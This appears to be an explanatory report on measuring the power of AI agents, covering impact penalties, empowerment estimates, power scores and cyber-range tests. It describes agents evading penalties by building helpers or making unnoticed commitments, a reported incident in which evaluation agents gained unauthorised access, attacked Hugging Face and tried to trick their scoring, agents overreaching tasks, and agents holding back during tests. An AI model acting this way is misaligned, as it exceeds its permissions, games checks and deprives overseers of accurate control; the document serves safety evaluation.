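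More generally, the penalty depends on what would happen if the agent began to pursue an auxiliary goal. The agent can program its helper to respond to that event by helping or hindering just enough to keep the agent's success at that goal at its original level. Since the agent never pursues the auxiliary goal, the helper never has to intervene. An office agent could do something similar by setting up a second agent that can pay invoices but refuses all requests from the first. The invoices would then get paid without enlarging the office agent's own menu.

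The inaction baseline works better. Doing nothing after building the helper no longer cancels the penalty, because the comparison is with a world that has no helper. If the helper starts to press the red button, the first robot's expected auxiliary reward rises and it is penalized. But the penalty then limits what the helper actually does rather than what the agent is able to do, which is a much weaker limit. Penalties on losses are harder to evade. If the robot gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. Armstrong therefore thinks the objection undermines attainable utility preservation, which was meant to limit power, much more than relative reachability.

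One reply is to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own. Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a helper precisely enough, since even a boulder that the robot sets rolling could press a button for it. The definition might be easier in an office, where the software records which agent started which. Developers already let language-model agents start sub-agents, so the problem can arise without spare robot parts. But with a log of these sub-agents, an evaluator would know whose permissions to add up.

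Another reply is to use the agent's main task as the auxiliary goal and penalise increases in its ability to achieve it. The helper makes the task easier, so building it should incur a penalty. However, the gain can still fail to show up in a comparison with a single idle step, because the agent could build the helper one step later. This version also stops protecting anything irrelevant to the task, such as a vase in another room.

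Using many auxiliary goals makes the trick harder, because the helper has to keep the agent's success at each of them unchanged. Armstrong accepts this but expects a more capable agent to satisfy more conditions, and notes that the agent only has to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. The agent may not need a helper if it can restrict its own future actions. For instance, if it makes itself unable to turn towards the red button, it can walk past the button without any apparent gain in power. The objection seems correct for the published formulas. How serious it is in practice depends on whether an agent can make such commitments without the overseer noticing.

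### Which goals, and whose

The main attraction of these penalties is that designers don't have to list the side effects in advance. They still have to choose the auxiliary goals, though, and Lindner and colleagues argue that the measures work well only if they include some idea of which changes matter. If the goals are the 13 options on the office agent's three menus, all with equal weight, the penalty for losing access to folder 7 is the same as for losing the ability to pay invoices.

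Turner and colleagues reply that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go together with the ability to achieve many others. If this were false, designers would need an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't cause side effects", but five were enough in the grid worlds. The SafeLife results are less reassuring. When Turner and colleagues used a random transformation of the screen as the auxiliary goal instead of the trained network's output, side effects fell by 48% in the task with random new cells but not at all in the task of removing red ones. Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the grid worlds, but using four or eight in SafeLife didn't repeat this pattern, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

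The strength of the penalty also needs tuning. In SafeLife, the agents became more cautious when the final λ was 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't cautious enough. This works only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous.

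A deeper objection is that the penalties measure the agent's options, although people's options matter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, and adds that an agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* criticises both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation for taking the agent's perspective.

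Suppose the office agent changes an employee's password and doesn't tell them the new one. The employee can't log in, but the agent can change the password back at any time. It has therefore lost no reachable states, and relative reachability gives no penalty if we ignore delay. The agent can also be penalized for an action that affects nobody else, such as deleting its own spare copy of a file, if that reduces what it can do.

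The agent's options are arguably a reasonable substitute for people's when both depend on the same things. If a robot breaks a machine, neither the robot nor the workers can use it. Measuring the agent's options also avoids modelling what people want and how they behave. But the substitute fails when an agent takes control of something without damaging it, which is when a measure of power matters most. One could instead keep the same formula and let Vₓ be a person's ability to achieve goal x. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power is close to this, and they describe its basic quantity as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

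### Language-model agents

Few researchers have applied these penalties to language-model agents. The original formulas depend on the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, which is hard to estimate for an agent that can write and run any program.

The closest application is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* by Overman and Bayati (2026), which keeps the structure of attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, so the penalty need not measure what the agent could do. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a version of attainable utility preservation in a theoretical design for agents that accept correction. The design ranks this version below deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch, and being truthful, but above performing the agent's task.

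Other work penalises particular harms directly. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do favours for one another, some of which damage the work of an absent team. A penalty for harming that team reduced the rate of harm in these cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5%, down from 77.5%). The penalty needs no measure of menus because the researchers had already decided whose interests to protect and what counted as harm.

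## Measuring the power of deployed AI agents

An evaluator can rarely calculate the best results a deployed agent could achieve. Evaluators usually have to work from a list of the agent's tools, records of what it has done, and some test results, and each of these is evidence about a different menu.

### Permitted, effective and perceived menus

An agent's permitted menu contains the outcomes its owner intends its tools and access rights to allow. Its effective menu contains the outcomes it can bring about, each with a known reliability. Its perceived menu contains the outcomes it believes it can bring about.

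The permitted, effective and perceived menus can each contain options that the others lack. If a company lets the office agent pay invoices but the agent always fills in the form wrongly, payment is on the permitted menu but not the effective one. If folder 7 feeds the public website and everybody has forgotten this, publishing a report is on the effective menu but not the permitted one. If the agent doesn't know about the website either, publishing isn't on its perceived menu. Turner and colleagues' second version of POWER is close to a measure of the perceived menu, since it includes only policies that the agent knows.

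In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an agent that misreads its menu. Given a menu S, the agent picks its favourite option from I(S), its interpretation of S, which may leave out some options and include others that aren't available. For example, an agent asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation might recommend one from a political science journal. The model requires only that if one menu contains another, the agent's interpretation of the first contains its interpretation of the second.

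This is enough to learn something about the agent's preferences. Suppose it chooses y from a small menu and x from a larger menu that contains the small one. It must have seen y in the small menu, so it also saw y in the larger one and preferred x. But many pairs of options never produce such evidence. An agent that never deletes the backups may prefer to keep them or may not realise that it can delete them, and its choices may not show which.

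Kops and Tsakas show that a stricter condition removes the ambiguity. If one interpreted menu contains another only when the real menus do the same, an evaluator can offer the options one at a time and infer from the agent's choices how it interprets every larger menu. Language-model agents are unlikely to be this consistent, but offering single options is still a simple way to find out whether an agent has misunderstood its tools.

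### A group of agents with more power than its members

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations on agents that it had not given access to the internet or to one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents gained both kinds of access and then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

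Judging these agents by their permissions would have badly underestimated them, and testing them one at a time would probably not have been enough either. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability would likely have missed, even with much more time. An agent on its own could not do some of the experiments, because they risked ending its run and only other agents could use the result. An agent that volunteered gave up its own options to enlarge the group's. The relevant measure is therefore close to Bervoets's Max rule, which is based on the best outcome that any combination of actions allows. METR adds that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped overall, since the agents sometimes interfered with one another.

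The agents' perceived menu also affected what they did. Early on, they found a way to produce answers that the scoring system would have accepted. They wrongly believed that the system also checked how they had obtained an answer, so they spent days looking for ways around a check that OpenAI had never implemented. According to OpenAI, this effort did not improve their scores. An evaluator who knew only what the agents could achieve might have predicted that they would submit their answers and stop.

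A perceived menu contains what an agent thinks it can do, whether or not it thinks it is allowed to. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. The evidence is unusually detailed, with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but it covers only 7 to 13 July in depth. The three investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

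### The same access, different power

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can gain access they have not been given. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network that follows many good security practices and has no deliberately planted weakness. Each model began with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's systems (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

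AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two newer OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older one succeeded in none. The other figures come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
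| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models were supposed to start with the same access, so ranking them by permissions alone would make them equal, even though their effective menus were very different. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than the designers had planned. An evaluator who relies on a company's own description of its permissions can easily miss such errors.

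The success rate in such a test is an indirect utility for a single goal. It satisfies monotonicity if the agent uses extra options well, and it violates anonymity because only one outcome counts. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. A high score shows that an agent can gain this kind of control without human help, but not that it would try to do so unasked or could succeed in a defended network. Zorz lists many of the differences from real companies: nobody was watching for attacks or responding to them, the network was small and used no cloud services, and AISI had turned off one of the usual protections. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also stresses that the models ran without the safeguards that apply to public use.

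When success is less certain, the size of the effective menu depends on the reliability that an evaluator requires. On an earlier AISI test with a weakly defended network, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With a threshold of 50%, the option is on the menu only for the later version, but with a threshold of 25%, it is on the menu for both. Even if the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. Reporting the success rate is therefore better than reporting only whether the agent has the option.

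### Estimating empowerment from transcripts

Tests with a fixed goal can miss abilities that nobody thought to test. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate how much an agent's actions tell us about what happens later, using only records of what it saw and did. Their measure is

E = the average of I(a; s\* | s),

where s is the present state, a is the agent's action, and s\* is a state some random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. This is effective empowerment, which depends on how the agent actually behaves.

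To estimate it, they train a neural network to pick out the text the agent saw later from among texts seen in other runs. The network does this both with and without knowing the agent's action. The more the action helps, the higher the estimate. In two simple games where they could also calculate the true values directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

Removing the instruction to reason before acting cut the score from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid navigation game, and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. The agents had the same moves available with and without the instruction, so their permitted menus did not change.

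Song and colleagues then tested four models on WebArena, a set of realistic websites. In three of the four areas, models with higher scores also did better on their tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part was comparing prices. With all four areas combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

The login experiment comes closest to measuring how an agent gains access. An agent had to find login details and enter them before it could manage a shop's website. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones −0.094 bits, although the method was not given the information that logging in was important. A monitor could use such jumps in the score to flag moments that deserve attention. But these tasks required logging in, so a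 jump doesn't show whether the access was authorised. True empowerment is also never negative, so the negative figure is an estimation error, about a third as large as the score for valid details.

Ordinary empowerment never falls when an agent gains an option, but effective empowerment can. Suppose the office agent saves a report half the time and otherwise does nothing, which gives it 1 bit. If it gains the ability to pay an invoice and from then on always does that, its score falls to 0. Effective empowerment therefore violates monotonicity, though like ordinary empowerment it satisfies simple anonymity. Whether near-duplicates add to the score depends on how the network represents text. If the network represents "paid €10" and "paid €10 million" in almost the same way, the score will not reflect the difference.

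A high score is evidence that an agent's actions have distinguishable effects, but those effects may be useless. In WebArena, one model left the test site in 40% of its runs on a discussion forum and browsed the real internet, which raised its score while it failed its tasks. In customer-service tests about retail orders, where every model failed at least 93% of the time, the smallest models scored highest because they invented invalid commands that produced many different error messages. A low score is even harder to interpret, because a powerful agent that reliably does the same thing in the same situation will score near zero. Song and colleagues note that the measure also leaves out an agent's influence over what others believe and decide.

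### Power scores in text games

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and co-authors introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to score power directly. It contains 134 text-based games in which people's choices have labels for deception, harm and power. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, give its power score as

Power = the average over playthroughs of Σ (physical energy + money + effects on well-being + social influence),

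where the sum runs over the scenarios in a playthrough. They tested several agents on ten of the games and scaled the results so that an agent choosing at random scored 100.

| Agent | Game points | Power score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for game reward | 29.7 | 164 |
| Trained for reward, with a penalty for harmful choices | 27.7 | 106 |
| Language model (Llama 2, 7 billion parameters) | 12.8 | 101 |

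The score adds up the influence an agent exerts, so unused options add nothing and the score does not rank menus. A player whose only action is to hand over a large sum could add to the score without having any choice, which violates simple anonymity. Adding the four quantities also requires an exchange rate between, for example, money and other people's well-being.

The agent trained for reward exerted 64% more influence than the random one, but most of the extra influence was unnecessary for winning. The agent with the penalty kept 93% of the points and lost 90% of the extra influence. So a high influence score may show only that nothing discouraged the agent from using power along the way. We can learn almost nothing about current language models from a small, old one that scored no better than chance on game points.

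### Testing whether an agent seeks power

These scores don't measure whether an agent wants power. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely overreached to complete them or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The July incident complicates this distinction. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. That is a short-term aim, but some agents joined to get credentials or equipment for the group to share, and OpenAI says that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and information that might be useful to the others. This resembles the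 instrumental convergence that Tarsney and Gallow dispute, but it is little evidence about agents with widely different goals, because all these agents aimed to pass similar tests.

To test for power-seeking, an evaluator could give an agent a task that it can finish with its existing tools and then offer it administrator access that it doesn't need. Some agents may accept almost anything, so the evaluator should also offer something that gives no power, such as a different colour scheme. Suppose the agent accepts the access 40% of the time. This is weak evidence of power-seeking if it accepts the colour scheme 35% of the time, but much stronger evidence if it accepts the colour scheme 5% of the time, especially if the pattern holds for other tasks. An agent that always refuses could still be very powerful, because the test measures whether an agent seeks power and not how much it has.

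### What people can still decide

Moon and Boudreaux argue that existing evaluations overlook how AI systems change who makes decisions. They recommend "agency evaluations" that measure when an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive groups, influences outcomes, or determines which alternatives people see. They also suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive groups in areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure.

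Human presence can mean two things. Suppose a company has two employees and an AI agent who can approve payments.

| Rule for approving a payment | Can the employees pay without the agent? | Can the agent pay without an employee? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and one employee must agree | No | No |
| Anyone can approve alone | Yes | Yes |
| Any two of the three must agree | Yes | No |

The first rule puts a person in every decisive group, but the employees can't pay anyone if the agent refuses. Only the third rule lets people both veto the agent's decisions and act without it. A threshold should therefore require that every decisive group include a person and that at least one consist entirely of people.

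These rules describe permitted menus, but if the agent can approve a payment in an employee's name, it can pay alone under the third rule too. An agency evaluation based only on formal votes will give a high score for human control in this case. Counting decisive groups, like counting options, weights each one equally, regardless of who belongs to the group or what it decides, unless the evaluator adds weights.

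Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary skills. For instance, a company could switch the agent off for a week and count the payments its staff manage to make. This would measure the employees' effective menu, which may be smaller than the set of payments they have permission to make if they have forgotten how to make them.

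### Comparing two access profiles

Suppose a company is choosing between two access profiles for its office agent. The documents profile lets the agent save reports in ten folders, email customers and book meetings. The support profile lets it save reports in one folder and reset passwords. The evaluator counts saving a report as one outcome, whichever folder it goes in, and tests each outcome 20 times. The support profile doesn't include paying invoices, but in some tests the agent uses its access to pay one anyway.

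| Outcome | Documents profile | Support profile |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 100% | 100% |
| Report saved | 95% | 95% |
| Customer emailed | 90% | – |
| Meeting booked | 80% | – |
| Password reset | – | 90% |
| Invoice paid | – | 30% |

The evaluator should check for inclusion first, because it doesn't depend on the agent's goals. If a failed attempt leaves everything unchanged, one profile includes another when its success rate is at least as high for every outcome. Neither profile meets that condition here, so inclusion doesn't rank them. But the support profile as tested includes the support profile as permitted, so the evaluator can say that closing the payment route would reduce the agent's power.

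Counting favours the documents profile, by a margin that depends on what we count.

| What we count, including doing nothing | Documents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Separate permissions | 13 | 3 |
| Different outcomes, as permitted | 4 | 3 |
| Outcomes that succeed at least half the time | 4 | 3 |
| Outcomes that succeed at least a quarter of the time | 4 | 4 |

To calculate a goal-weighted score, the evaluator multiplies each success rate by the weight of the matching goal and adds the results. The evaluator uses one set of weights for usual requests and another for an attacker who controls the agent.

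| | Usual requests | Attacker in control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 5% | 5% |
| Report saved | 50% | 5% |
| Customer emailed | 25% | 25% |
| Meeting booked | 10% | 5% |
| Password reset | 5% | 20% |
| Invoice paid | 5% | 40% |
| **Documents profile** | 83.0% | 36.3% |
| **Support profile, as permitted** | 57.0% | 27.8% |
| **Support profile, as tested** | 58.5% | 39.8% |

The documents profile ranks higher for usual requests. For an attacker, it also ranks higher if we count only permissions, but the support profile ranks higher once we include the payment route. An evaluator who read only the permissions would have told the company that the support profile was safer in both cases.

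The company doesn't have to accept either set of weights to use the result. Let E, M, P and I be the weights for emailing a customer, booking a meeting, resetting a password and paying an invoice. The documents profile gives more power exactly when

0.9E + 0.8M > 0.9P + 0.3I.

The other two goals cancel out because both profiles achieve them equally often. A company that makes large payments might give I a much higher value and see whether the order changes.

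With the attacker's weights, the order also depends on the 30% success rate for payments, measured from only 6 successes in 20 attempts. The two profiles would tie at a rate of about 21%, which is within the 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%, so the tests don't show which profile gives an attacker more power. At the same observed rate, the evaluator would need about 100 attempts to rule out a tie. If each attempt cost as much as the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's network, testing this one outcome would cost about $17,000.

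### What failed attempts can show

Suppose the agent never paid an invoice in 20 runs, then paid those six after the evaluator mentioned that a route existed. The 20 failures suggest a success rate below about 14%, and an evaluator who stopped there would have ranked the documents profile higher for an attacker. The 14% figure applies to an agent without a hint, but an attacker could easily supply one. A failed attempt shows that an agent didn't succeed with a particular prompt, budget and set of tools, so an estimate based on failures is a lower bound on what it could achieve with better ones. An agent that holds back during tests will also look less powerful than it is.

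AISI's results have this limitation. Zorz reports AISI's view that better supporting software, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve performance. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier assessment of the same model, reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but GPT-6 Astra later solved AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The targets were different, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but the later one shows that the earlier result was not a ceiling on the model's abilities.

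A success rate measured in one setting can also be too high for others. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the office agent would never pay an invoice if a payment checker held every request. Good environments also take a long time to build. According to Constantin, AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. Estimating empowerment from existing records takes less work, and Song and colleagues put the extra computation at about 5% of the cost of collecting the records.

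Other agents can also raise the success rate. If five copies of the office agent each have an independent 30% chance of paying the invoice, at least one succeeds 83% of the time. They would do even better if they shared what they learned. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's network alone, but OpenAI says agents running it reproduced one part of the July attack and copied some private data. So the success rate of one agent tested in isolation is a poor guide to what a company's agents could do together, unless the company can be confident that they will stay isolated.
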